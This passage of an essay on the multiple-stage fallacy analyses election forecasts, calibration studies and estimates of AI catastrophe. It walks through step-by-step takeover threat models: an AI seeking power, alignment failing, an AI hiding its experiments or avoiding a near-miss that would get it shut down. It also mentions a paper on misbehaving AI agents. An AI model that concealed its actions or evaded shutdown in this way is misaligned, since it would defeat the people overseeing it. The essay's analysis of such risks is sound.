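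The polling profession's own review was less critical of the national polls. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023), by a committee of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, found them "generally correct and accurate by historical standards". They had given Clinton 52% or 53% of the vote for the two main candidates, and she received 51%. The errors were larger in some states. Trump's share of the two-party vote exceeded the polls by about five points in strongly Republican states and two in swing states, but hardly at all in strongly Democratic ones. Since each point added to Trump's share is a point taken from Clinton's, the swing-state polls were off by four points on the lead, the same as Wang's figure.

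Similar states shared a polling error that other states didn't have, so this pattern doesn't look much like one swing across the whole country. FiveThirtyEight's simulations allowed for this kind of regional and demographic error. Wang doubted that such detail adds much to the national probability, though it may improve the estimates for individual states.

Forecasters could have known from past polls that the stated margins of error were too small. A poll of 800 people usually comes with a margin of about ±3.5 points, which covers only chance differences in who was sampled. Pollsters often calculate it as if they had drawn a simple random sample, ignoring the extra uncertainty from weighting the answers. Such a margin implies a typical error of about 1.8 points in a candidate's share. In state-level contests between 1998 and 2014, polls from the last three weeks of the campaign were typically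 off by about 3.5 points. Part of that error, about two points on average, was common to all the polls in a contest, so averaging the polls would not have removed it.

Undecided voters were another reason for caution in 2016. In an interview (Pazzanese, 2017, *Statistician Nate Silver says conventional wisdom, not data, killed 2016 election forecasts*), Silver recalled final national polling averages of roughly 46% to 43%, compared with 49% to 46% in 2012. The lead was the same, but more voters had not settled on either candidate, and they could move toward the same one in many states at once. Wang likewise thought that undecided Republicans returning to their party were a likely cause of the miss. Silver considered the 30% forecast for Trump a success and thought that anyone who had given Trump a 1% chance deserved to lose some reputation.

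### Later models

For 2020, Wang set a minimum of two points for the shared error, which would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning in 2016. In a post for the Princeton Election Consortium, he explained that the old figure was left over from a script set up in May 2016, and that by October it had seemed wrong to change it suddenly. The post gives Clinton's 2016 lead as 1.1 points, half the 2.2 published at the time, so the two-point minimum seems to correspond to four points on the earlier scale. That would explain why 68% is so close to the 69% calculated above.

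For its 2020 model, The Economist derived the correlations between states from political and demographic variables, so that states with similar voters tended to move together. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who worked on that model, criticized FiveThirtyEight's model in *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020). In some of FiveThirtyEight's simulations Trump won New Jersey or even California, yet he won the whole election in implausibly few of them. Gelman thought a Trump victory in California would most likely come only as part of a national landslide.

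He guessed that FiveThirtyEight had given each state an extra wide-tailed error, independent of the other states. Suppose, for example, that Trump wins California in 1 simulation out of 1,000, always in a landslide that also wins him the presidency. Independent errors then add 9 simulations in which he wins California by a fluke and has only his usual 10% chance of the presidency. He now wins the election in about 2 of the 10 simulations in which he carries California. The extra errors, meant to make the forecast more cautious, have weakened the dependence between states and lowered P(presidency|California) from 100% to 19%.

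Gelman also criticised the tails of the Economist's forecast. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, he compared an ordinary bell curve with a fatter-tailed one. The chance of a result more than three units above the centre is about 0.1% on the first and 2% on the second. He didn't expect switching curves to change the full forecast by that much, but the modeller's choice matters most for extreme results because polls offer little direct evidence about them.

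The polls underestimated Trump's support again in 2020. Three days after the vote, with several states still counting, *Presidential Polling Error* (Wang, 2020) found that the state polls had been slightly more accurate than in 2016 overall but less accurate in strongly pro-Trump states. The final count showed a larger national polling error than in 2016. Joe Biden still won because his lead in the polls was larger than the error.

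After 2016, Wang decided to emphasize margins over win probabilities. In 2024, his Princeton Election Consortium showed Kamala Harris with 265 electoral votes, within a range of 239 to 292, and 0.3 points short of a tie. RacetotheWH, another forecasting site, put as much work into estimating the odds of an upset in each state as into the expected margin, and tested possible warning signs against past elections. Trump won all seven main swing states, leaving Harris with 226 electoral votes, below Princeton's range. If each of the seven had been an independent coin flip, his chance of winning them all would have been 1 in 128, or 0.8%.

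## Why do people avoid near-certain probabilities for single steps, and what does that cost?

Marking down near-certain steps, the third fault on Yudkowsky's list, can make an estimate too low even when the steps are independent, unlike in the 2016 example, where the steps shared polling errors.

### What a small discount does to a chain

If a plan needs six independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success, the chance that all six succeed is 0.95^6, or 74%. A cautious forecaster who gives each step 85% gets only 38%, because lowering the estimate from 95% to 85% triples each step's chance of failure, from 5% to 15%.

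| Probability given to each step | Chance that 6 steps all succeed | Chance that 24 steps all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 98% | 91% |
| 95% | 74% | 29% |
| 85% | 38% | 2% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1 in 17 million |

For 24 steps to have a 90% chance of all succeeding, each needs a probability of about 99.6%, or roughly one failure in 230 attempts. Few people would offer a number that high unprompted, though it is accurate for many events. At least two dozen things have to go right for a scheduled flight to arrive, from the fuelling to the landing gear. Someone who gave each of them a 95% chance would expect about seven flights in ten to fail.

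If each step is given a 50% probability, a chain of n steps has a probability of 1 in 2^n, which approaches zero as steps are added, whatever the steps are about. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has used this arithmetic to criticize a six-premise estimate of the risk of an AI takeover.

A forecaster who pulls every probability towards 50% will understate the joint probability if all the steps are likely, but may overstate it if some are unlikely. For example, if five steps deserve 95% and a sixth deserves 5%, the joint probability is 3.9%. Giving 85% to the first five and 15% to the last produces 6.7%.

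### Evidence that probabilities drift towards the middle

In a standard experiment on confidence, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how sure they are, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. They are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff reported in 1977 that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about three-quarters right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard–easy effect. It also appeared in an experiment that gave 150 people a general-knowledge test, and telling them their results immediately made no significant difference.

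The near-certain steps in a chain are its easy questions, so the effect gives some support to the claim that people underestimate their probabilities. But part of the effect may come from how researchers sort the questions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated woman answers 100 questions with 80% confidence in each and gets 80 right. A researcher then splits the questions into the 50 that turned out easy and the 50 that turned out hard, and finds that the woman got 46 of the easy ones right (92%) and 34 of the hard ones (68%). She now looks underconfident on the easy questions and overconfident on the hard ones, although she couldn't have known which were which.

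Random error can also lower high estimates on average, because a probability can't exceed 100%. Suppose a forecaster's considered view of a step is 95%, but the number she gives is equally likely to be 10 points too low or 10 points too high. Half the time she says 85%, and the other half she says 100% because she can't say 105%. Her average is 92.5%. If her errors on six such steps are independent, the product of her estimates averages 63% instead of 74%.

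Some people may also say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. That is harmless as an answer to one question, but five such answers multiply to about 3%, so a forecaster who knows nothing about any of the five steps ends up 97% sure that the outcome will not happen.

Forecasting researchers often try to undo the drift by *extremising*, which means pushing an averaged forecast towards 0 or 100%. One common method raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 60% becomes 67%, and 85% becomes 95%.

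Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, tested this method on forecasts by AI language models. They found that the forecasts were too close to 50%, often giving about 60% to an event that deserved 85%. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The average of ten forecasts per question scored 0.1140, and pushing it outward with the √3 power improved the score to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The method also improved predictions by superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, with the best score at a power of 1.72.

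A year later, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to GPT-5.1's forecasts on a newer set of questions. It made them less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542. So language models don't always hedge in a way that this correction can fix.

Extremising can work even if the individual forecasters were not timid. The usual justification for it, according to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, is that experts have different information. Suppose two people start at 50%, see independent pieces of evidence, and each correctly moves to 70%. Anyone who had seen both pieces would say 84%, because each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3. The average of the two forecasts is still 70%, so it needs to be extremised even though neither person made a mistake.

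50% is also not always the right point to push away from. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) redefines extremising as a shift away from the average outcome, which for a yes-or-no event is the base rate, or how often such events happen. If a type of event happens 5% of the time and the averaged forecast is 15%, the forecasters have found reasons to think it unusually likely. Pushing their forecast away from 50% would lower it to about 5% and ignore those reasons, while pushing it away from the base rate would raise it. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) cites evidence that extremising can improve averaged forecasts of international events, but criticises the usual techniques as ad hoc fixes to averages that rest on a poor model.

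When a forecast multiplies several steps, whether someone pushes the steps or the product away from 50% matters as much as the size of the push. Six steps at 85% each multiply to 38%. Raising the odds of each step to the power √3 turns 85% into 95% and raises the product to 75%. Making the same adjustment to the product instead lowers it to 30%, because 38% is below 50%. A forecaster can't tell which to adjust from the method's success with single averaged forecasts.

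### Evidence of overconfidence

Yudkowsky worried about readers who have learned to distrust figures like 90%, but a good deal of evidence supports their distrust.

In 1977, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic asked people hundreds of general-knowledge questions and found that those who were virtually certain of an answer were often wrong. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports a much larger study of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Each official estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Of the statements they gave a 90% chance, only 57% were true. If someone gave each of six independent steps a 90% chance, but each had only a 57% chance of happening, they would put the chance of all six at 53% when it was really about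 3%.

The officials were also too extreme at the low end of the scale, where 32% of the statements they gave a 10% chance were true. These were quick survey answers, so they reflect intuition more than careful analysis. Two minutes of training significantly reduced the overconfidence.

The study compares the officials with forecasters from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited more than 2,000 people to forecast international politics. Those forecasters were better calibrated, but outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened only about 85% of the time. If they gave each of six independent steps a 95% chance, multiplying their estimates would put the chance of all six happening at 74%, while their record implies about 38%.

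Expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and US weather forecasters, who all get regular feedback on their judgements, show little or no overconfidence, according to *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts working on the Middle East and found that the analysts were underconfident. A study of 99 forecasts by US intelligence analysts found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others.

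Overconfidence is most common when individuals answer hard questions without feedback. Underconfidence is more common on easy questions and in averages of many people's forecasts. The steps in a forecast about future technology usually include both hard and easy questions, and nobody gets feedback on either for years, so calibration research doesn't support applying a single correction to every step.

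One forecaster can show both patterns at once. Suppose she judges 100 steps that should get 95% and 100 that should get 75%, and in each group she gives one step in five the other group's probability. She then gives the steps that should get 95% an average of only 91%, which is too low. But she is overconfident about the steps she gives 95%. A fifth of them should get 75%, so only 91% of them occur.

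Critics of chains usually compare the probability someone gave a step with the probability it deserved. Calibration studies instead compare stated probabilities with what happened, because researchers can't observe what a step deserved. A reader who sees six of a forecaster's steps marked 95%, and knows nothing else about them, should treat each as 91% and the chain as 57%. If the reader has separate evidence that the steps are safe, they should put each one back to 95%.

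### Modest steps, immodest products

People who have seen the evidence of overconfidence might decide never to be more than 95% sure of anything. But if they cap each step of a 59-step chain at 95%, the product is at most 4.8%, so they break their own rule by being more than 95% sure that at least one step will fail. In the six-step example, lowering each step from 95% to 85% raises the forecaster's confidence that the plan will fail from 26% to 62%. Lowering the estimates is cautious only if failure is the safe assumption.

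How a forecaster should express self-doubt depends on what she doubts. If she worries that she makes separate mistakes about separate steps, as in the example with 95% and 75%, adjusting each number makes sense. If she worries that her whole understanding of the subject is wrong, all the steps share a single doubt, and lowering each number counts it six times. She could instead allow for it once, after multiplying. For example, putting 80% weight on her 74% estimate and 20% on a fallback of 50% gives 69%.

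### Two estimates of AI catastrophe

Liam Robins, a mathematics student at George Washington University, has published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, often written P(doom), in two successive years. Each estimate multiplies the probabilities of a long list of steps, yet neither is small.

The list comes from Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk. It contains 11 reasons to think that AI will not destroy humanity, and a believer in doom has to reject them all. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, gave each claim a probability, after merging two that seemed to repeat each other and leaving out a general complaint about the reasoning of people who predict doom. Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, went through the list again. Reversing the claims gives eight steps towards catastrophe.

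| Step towards catastrophe | 2025, as revised | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at all significant mental tasks arrives by 2040 | 85% | 95% |
| AI goes far beyond human intelligence | 99% | 99% |
| It can be a physical threat | 99% | 99% |
| Its intelligence does not make it morally good | 70% | 85% |
| It tries to take over, because it has expansionary goals that conflict with ours | 75% | 75% |
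| Deliberate efforts to align it with human wishes fail | 80% | 80% |
| People fail to stop it | 80% | 70% |
| It does not spare humanity | 99% | 99% |
| **Product of the eight steps** | **27.7%** | **32.9%** |
| Added by a second route | 9.8% | 9.3% |
| **Total** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |

The second route covers futures in which AI is harmless, good or successfully aligned, but things still go badly. Robins gave futures with such AI an 80% chance of peace, and counting the other 20% as doom reproduces his published totals. His original 2025 total was 30.6%, and he raised it within two weeks by increasing the chance that AI tries to take over from 50% to 75%. In the debate that Shapira published as *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End*, Robins said that a paper by the AI company Anthropic on misbehaving AI agents had changed his mind.

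The totals stayed high because Robins was willing to assign 99% three times. If he had capped every step at 85%, the 2026 product would have fallen from 33% to 19%. He did use a middling number for at least one step he felt unable to judge. In 2025 he wrote that he had "no clue" whether an objective morality exists, and gave a 30% chance that intelligence leads to moral goodness. Shapira gave it 2%, and using that number alone would raise the eight-step product by 40%. By 2026 Robins had lowered his estimate to 15%.

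The example shows that a long list of steps need not drive the answer towards zero, but it doesn't show that 42% is accurate. Shapira warned in the debate that the claims were not independent events whose probabilities anyone could rigorously multiply. He also believed the risk was high when he drew up the list, and a believer's list of objections will naturally include some that are easy to dismiss, which add near-certain steps to the chain. A sceptic's list might have few such steps.

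Robins still ended 2025 with a headline figure of 3.38%, because he then multiplied the 37.5% by three more numbers. He multiplied by 0.75 because earlier predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters in one study put the risk at 0.12% on average, and by 0.6 because AI developers and government officials did not seem alarmed. Together these discounts cut the estimate by 91%.

Robins called the discounts "Bayes factors", but a Bayes factor multiplies the odds, not the probability. Multiplying the odds by the same three numbers would have given 5.1%. The difference is greater for higher starting probabilities. A commenter on the article pointed out that these discounts capped the final answer at 9%, even if every step towards catastrophe were certain. Shapira objected that Robins had chosen three considerations that lowered the figure, when a little more thought might have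 turned up others that raised it. Robins replied that he had picked the most relevant ones. But he had believed before he started that the risk was between 1% and 5%, and he acknowledged in the article that readers should be suspicious when an analysis confirms what its author already thought.

In 2026 Robins withdrew two of the discounts. He now argued that humanity's survival so far was weak evidence, because nobody would be alive to record an extinction, and he called his earlier trust in developers and officials politically naive. He kept the superforecasters' median estimate of 0.88% by 2050 but now averaged it with his own 42.22%, giving theirs 60% of the weight, which produced 17.42%. The superforecasters' estimate was for any AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a lower bar than extinction.

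Most of the rise in the headline figure came from this change of method. With the old discounts, the new total of 42.2% would have produced a headline figure of 3.8%. Robins admitted that the 60% weight on the superforecasters was largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given 9%, and a weight of 40%, 26%.

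## Is it enough to say that each step is conditional on the ones before?

Forecasters who know about the multiple-stage fallacy often say in advance that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If the probabilities really are conditional, multiplying them is valid. But a forecaster can write "given the earlier steps" beside a number without changing it, so readers have to look at how she arrived at it.

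### What conditioning asks for

To condition properly, she has to ask what sort of world would have made the earlier steps happen, and that question is easy to skip.

In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson distinguish the indicative mood (suppose that something did happen) from the subjunctive (suppose that it were to happen). If the commuter who wants to be home by six supposes that the bus did come on time tonight, she should infer that the road is probably clear and raise her probability of a clear road from 70% to 95%. If she supposes that the bus were to come on time, she may keep her original expectations about traffic and imagine the bus arriving on time regardless, which leaves her probability at 70%. The chain rule requires the indicative figure, 95%. A forecaster who uses the subjunctive by mistake may multiply marginal probabilities while believing that she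 has conditioned.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post tried the exercise on Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which lists about 30 things that could go wrong. Kaufman's numbers implied roughly a 3% chance that freezing and storing a body would go well. If it did go well, the commenter argued, there should be an explanation other than luck, and a simple one is that cryonics had become big and successful. In that world, people would be more likely to develop the technology for recovering the information in a frozen brain, and failure to develop it was the largest remaining risk. The commenter thought that about nine in ten of the later failure probabilities would fall, though some could rise. Repeating this for 30 events, with a longer list of earlier successes each time, is a lot of work, and the commenter doubted that Kaufman had managed it.

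### Do people update enough on events they only imagine?

Yudkowsky guessed that an imagined surprise changes people's minds less than a real one, and wondered whether this was "some sort of reverse hindsight bias". In standard probability theory, the probability someone gives to A after learning B should equal the probability she gave beforehand to A on the supposition that B is true.

Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested whether ordinary judgement works this way. In three experiments, supposing B changed people's estimates of A's probability less than learning B did, which is the direction Yudkowsky guessed. But people can also overreact to news, so the experiments don't show which of the two estimates was more accurate.

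In a long chain, even a partial failure to update can make the final estimate much too low. In the card game used earlier to model Trump's six stages, full updating gives 14% and no updating gives 1.6%. A forecaster who moves each figure only halfway from 50% to the correct value gets 50%, 58%, 62.5%, 65%, 67% and 68%. These multiply to 5.4%, well under half the right answer, even though she conditioned every step on the ones before.

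People can also update too little on things they have actually seen, which psychologists call conservatism. The psychologist Ward Edwards described a typical case in 1968. One bag contains 70% red poker chips and 30% blue, and another has the proportions reversed. Someone picks a bag at random, draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Most people say there is a 70% to 80% chance that this is the mostly red bag. The correct figure is 97%, because each of the four extra red chips multiplies the odds by 7/3.

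In experiments on multi-stage inference in the 1970s, Charles Gettys and colleagues asked people to reason from evidence to an uncertain intermediate event, and from there to a conclusion. People tended to treat the most likely intermediate event as certain, which made their conclusions too extreme. The same habit could make a forecaster's estimate for a chain of steps too low or too high. If she thinks the first step will probably fail, she may keep picturing that failure when she judges the later steps, and rate them too low. If she thinks it will probably succeed, she may forget to discount for the chance that it fails, and rate the outcome too high.

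People can also update some estimates and neglect others. In *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, mock jurors estimated the chances of two possible causes, abuse and a blood disorder, as evidence arrived in stages. Evidence about bruises changed their estimates for abuse but barely moved the average for the disorder, from 27% to 28%. If the disorder can cause bruises too, both estimates should have risen. A later blood test raised the average for the disorder to 94.5%, so the jurors were willing to revise an estimate sharply when the evidence bore directly on it. By analogy, a forecaster may revise the steps with an obvious link to an earlier success and overlook those with an indirect one.

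These experiments make Yudkowsky's conjecture plausible. But none of them asked people to estimate a chain of five or six conditional probabilities about the future, so they don't show how much a typical product estimate understates the probability.

### Shared assumptions and rival forecasters

In 2023, a LessWrong user called aront argued that chains give low answers even when forecasters use conditional probabilities, mainly because forecasters understate how much the steps depend on each other. This can happen when a single general belief influences several steps. For example, someone who expects change to be gradual may doubt both that advanced AI will be hard to align with human wishes and that it could suddenly take power. If she is asked to suppose that alignment proved hard, she can accept this and still expect gradual change. She would then still doubt a takeover, even though hard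 alignment would be evidence against the belief behind that doubt.

aront's other argument concerns the people who disagree with the forecaster. Nobody would bother to estimate most of these chains if somebody else didn't think the outcome likely. When an early step that she doubted comes true, it is evidence for that other person's whole view, including the parts about later steps. aront compares her to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. The trader should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing, despite having learned nothing about Boeing.

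Suppose a forecaster thinks each of five steps has a 30% chance if her own view of the subject is right, and a 90% chance if a rival's view is right. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the rival's view is right. The steps are independent under either view.

| Steps that have occurred | Her confidence in the rival's view | Her probability for the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 36% |
| 1 | 25% | 45% |
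| 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 84% |

Multiplying the last column gives 6.1%. Giving every step 36% would have produced 0.6%. To reach the higher figure, she has to expect that after three successes she would mostly believe a rival she now thinks is probably wrong. aront thinks this is especially hard because she may know that the rival has been right without understanding how the rival reasons.

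The effect depends on the two views disagreeing about the early steps. If her own view had given the first step an 85% chance, its success would have raised her confidence in the rival view only from 10% to 10.5%. So when an argument starts with steps nearly everyone accepts, their success should add little to our confidence in its author's view.

aront also cites a theorem about logical inductors, which are idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Suppose an efficient procedure generates an endless series of statements, all consistent with the reasoner's axioms. On the supposition that the statements so far are true, the probability the reasoner gives to the next one approaches 100% as the series gets longer. The theorem supports the idea that a good reasoner learns to trust a source that keeps being right, but it gives no figure for a chain of five or six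 steps.

aront looked for empirical support in the reviews of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which estimates the risk of an AI takeover from six premises. The reviewers had each given their own probabilities for the premises. For each of the 15 pairs of premises, aront calculated whether reviewers who gave one a high probability also tended to give the other a high probability. The correlation was positive for 13 pairs. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely and independent, the chance of seeing so few negative ones would be only 0.4%.

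aront told readers to put almost no trust in this calculation. The 15 correlations aren't independent, because each premise appears in five of them, and aront wondered aloud whether the result would have gone into the post if it had pointed the other way. Preparing the data also meant leaving out one reviewer and splitting another's combined figures evenly among several premises.

A more basic problem is that the correlations describe how reviewers' answers are related, while the forecaster needs to know how the events are related. Suppose one reviewer gives 80% to each of two steps and another gives 20% to each. Their answers are perfectly correlated, yet both reviewers may regard the steps as independent, and either could be right. Conversely, two steps might always occur together, but if every reviewer gave the same pair of numbers, their answers would show no correlation.

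The disagreement still matters to a reader who doesn't know which reviewer to believe. If she trusts them equally, her probability for both steps is the average of 64% and 4%, or 34%. If she instead averages their answers for each step first, she gets 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. So aront's correlations are a reason not to average the reviewers' answers step by step, but they don't show that any reviewer conditioned badly.

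One commenter replied to aront with a chain of probabilities, apparently as a joke. A very good estimator might have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the harder steps after it, which gives only an 8% chance of not underestimating any of the six. This chain contains the mistake the commenter was mocking, because someone who has judged five difficult steps without underestimating any is probably good at this, so their chance on the sixth should be higher than 50%.

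### Five stages to an AI catastrophe

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs about philosophy as Bentham's Bulldog, relied on the conditional defence in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He was reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with anything like present methods, everyone will die. Adelstein sees five points at which the catastrophe could fail to happen, and getting past each one is a step towards it.

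| Step towards catastrophe | Adelstein | With moderate shifts |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% | 95% |
| Ordinary training does not make them safe | 30% | 50% |
| More sophisticated alignment methods do not either | 30% | 50% |
| No near-miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% | 60% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% | 90% |
| **Product** | **2.6%** | **13%** |

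He called it "totally fucking insane" that the risk was as high as 2.6%. He had first given the last step a probability of 70%, for a total of 2.3%, but raised that step's probability after learning that advanced AI models might soon run on a personal computer.

Adelstein knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He wrote that each probability was conditional on the other safeguards having failed. He also thought that his steps were less strongly correlated than Silver's. If Trump got through the first three stages, he seemed very likely to get through the rest. But Adelstein thought it was far from guaranteed that everyone would die if people built a misaligned AI and no warning stopped it.

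Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, replied in *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Harms agreed that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful and that Adelstein had avoided the most obvious mistakes. But a forecaster can still commit the fallacy while telling himself that he is conditioning on the earlier stages. Harms therefore examined the reasons Adelstein gave for each number to see whether he had really conditioned.

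The clearest problem is in the two alignment steps. Adelstein gave a 70% chance that ordinary training, mainly rewarding an AI for behaviour that people approve of, would be enough. If it wasn't, he gave better methods a 70% chance of working. One of his reasons for the second estimate was that developers can direct an AI's drives through reinforcement learning, but that is the same reward-based training that has already failed by this step. Harms called this double counting and suggested merging the two steps into one, with a 91% chance that alignment succeeds one way or another (70% plus 70% of the remaining 30%).

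The size of the error depends on how much the methods have in common. Suppose each method has a 95% chance of working if alignment is easy and a 20% chance if it is hard. If alignment is twice as likely to be easy as hard, each method has a 70% chance overall, as in Adelstein's estimate. But if ordinary training fails, alignment is very likely hard, and the better methods have only a 28% chance of working. Their probability of failing rises from 30% to 72%, which raises the probability of the whole chain from 2.6% to 6.2%. Adelstein could reply that his 70% already allowed for this. If so, his estimate for the better methods before learning whether ordinary training had failed should have been well above 70%.

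A commenter, 1a3orn, objected that Harms had read "RLHF" (reinforcement learning from human feedback) too literally, and that Adelstein had meant current alignment methods in general. Harms checked with Adelstein and conceded the point. The correction helps Adelstein against Harms's criticisms of that one technique, but it makes the double counting worse. If "RLHF" covers everything developers now do, its failure rules out more of the reasons for optimism about the next step.

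Harms found a similar slip in the last step. Adelstein doubted that an AI could kill everyone partly because it might need to run experiments that it couldn't hide. But this step applies only if nothing the AI did led people to shut it down, so Harms asked why it would need to hide the experiments. Under that condition, this reason for doubt is much weaker, and the 80% should be higher.

The objection to the shutdown step is less convincing. Harms complained that the AI must be strong enough to count as superintelligent yet weak enough for people to catch it. Adelstein answers that weaker AIs with similar aims would give the warning first. But then people would be stopping superintelligence before anyone built it. That possibility belongs to the first step, where Adelstein had already listed a global ban among his reasons for doubt. The two steps probably overlap somewhat, but correcting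 for this in the first step would change little, because the total would rise only to 2.9% even if superintelligence were certain.

Harms also listed five things that a successful shutdown requires. The AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, band together, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. At 80% each, these multiply to 33%, far below Adelstein's 60%. Harms borrowed the arithmetic from Adelstein, who had used it to show how quickly the risk of doom shrinks. It has the same weakness here, because a scare big enough to unite governments would probably also help them keep a ban in place. The later steps should therefore be given more than 80% once the earlier ones have happened.

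One argument in Adelstein's review fits poorly with his claim to have conditioned each step on the earlier ones. He acknowledged that many people he respects put the risk much higher, but replied that on an outside view many of the steps are considerably uncertain, so the total would still be low. Taking an outside view means judging a case by general considerations, such as how similar cases turned out, without working through its details. In a footnote he imagined someone who finds the details too hard and gives each of the five steps 50%, which yields 1/32, or about 3%. Harms thought it unreasonable to divide the future into specific conditional worlds and then fall back on general uncertainty inside each one. The result also depends on the number of steps. Harms preferred two, that people build superintelligence and that it then goes badly, and giving each of those 50% yields 25%.

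A reader of the LessWrong version of the review asked why Adelstein combined his probabilities as if they were independent, when any mistakes in them were likely to be correlated. Multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but the objection does apply to mistakes in the estimates. If Adelstein is too optimistic about ordinary training, he is probably too optimistic about better methods as well. Suppose he gives his own figures and those in the table's last column a 50% chance each of being right. Averaging the figures for each step and multiplying gives 6.3%, but averaging the two totals gives 7.7%. In this example, the correlation between mistakes changes the result less than allowing for the higher figures does.

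No step changes by more than 20 percentage points in the last column of the table, yet the product is five times as large. Most of that increase comes from the two alignment steps, because raising both from 30% to 50% multiplies the answer by 2.8. Adelstein called a risk of 0.2% to 10% "reasonable" and one of 10% to 75% "high", so the shifts would move his estimate from "reasonable" to "high". They show that a small amount of poor conditioning would be enough to matter, and that the argument should be mainly about alignment. They do not show that 13% is correct, since someone who shifted every step the other way by similar amounts could get well below 1%.

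Liron Shapira had raised the multiple-stage objection with Adelstein in Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), where he called the error a "Type 2 Conjunction Fallacy". Neither changed the other's mind, and Shapira kept his estimate of 50%. Commenting on Harms's reply, he admitted that, although he had named the fallacy, he had not been able to pin down what was wrong with the stages as Harms had.

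### When conditioning lowers a later step

Correct conditioning can lower later probabilities as well as raise them, because the dependence between steps can be negative. A forecaster therefore can't fix every chain by raising all the later numbers. In Adelstein's chain, an AI that ordinary training has plainly failed to tame might misbehave where everyone can see it. People would then be more likely to shut it down, so the probability that nobody does should fall.

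Conditioning on earlier steps can raise or lower a later step's probability, depending on why the earlier steps happened. Suppose 80 of 100 misaligned superintelligences are strong enough to take over, and, as in Adelstein's figures, 40 of the 100 never cause a near-miss that leads people to shut them down. If strong AIs are good at hiding, those 40 might include 36 strong ones. The last step, being strong enough to take over, should then get 90%, and the whole chain comes to 2.9%. But if strong AIs usually cause a near-miss while gaining power, and weak ones rarely do, the 40 might include only 24 strong ones. The last step should then get 60%, and the chain comes to 1.9%.

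In both stories, 80% of the AIs are strong and 40% cause no decisive near-miss. A forecaster who leaves the last step at 80% assumes that an AI's strength is unrelated to whether it causes a decisive near-miss. That may be true, but it is a claim about the world, as those two percentages are, and she should be able to defend it.

### Checking the numbers

The chain rule works in any order, so a forecaster can test her conditional probabilities by reversing the steps and checking that the product stays the same. Suppose the commuter estimates that the bus is punctual on 70% of evenings and that the road is clear on 95% of those, which makes the chance of both 66.5%. She then estimates that the road is clear on 70% of evenings and that the bus is punctual on 80% of those, which makes it 56%. At least one of her figures must be wrong, and she can look for the mistake before she knows anything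 about tonight's traffic.

It is more revealing to reverse Adelstein's alignment steps and start with the chance that the best available methods fail. If they do, ordinary training alone would almost certainly have failed too, so the second step's probability is close to 100%. The first must then be about 9% to give the same combined probability. Adelstein would have to defend a 91% chance that the best methods succeed, a much bolder claim than either of his 70% figures seemed to be.

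The reversal test misses the important error of using marginal probabilities throughout, because the product is then the same in both directions. The commuter who multiplies 70% by 70% gets 49% whichever step she takes first. She should estimate each later step twice, once by itself and once given the earlier steps. If the two estimates are the same, she is claiming that the steps are independent and should ask herself whether she believes it.

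She can also estimate the last step first, before she gets used to giving middling numbers. For Silver's chain, the question might have been, "It is July 2016, and Trump has arrived at the convention with a majority of the delegates. How likely is he to leave without the nomination?" The 50% that Silver gave the last stage is much harder to defend when the question is put this way. She can then remove the earlier successes one at a time, starting with the most recent, and see whether her probability for the last step changes. If it never does, she probably hasn't been conditioning on them.

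A forecaster who finds that she has updated too little should not simply add ten points to every later step. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post credited him with observing that people who have been warned about a bias may correct too little or too much, and are bad at telling which they have done. A safer method is to write down why the earlier steps might have succeeded, give each explanation a weight, and work out the next probability under each, as in the table of rival views. Other people can then dispute her explanations, which they couldn't do if she gave only a percentage.

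## What does a chain miss when there are other routes to the outcome?

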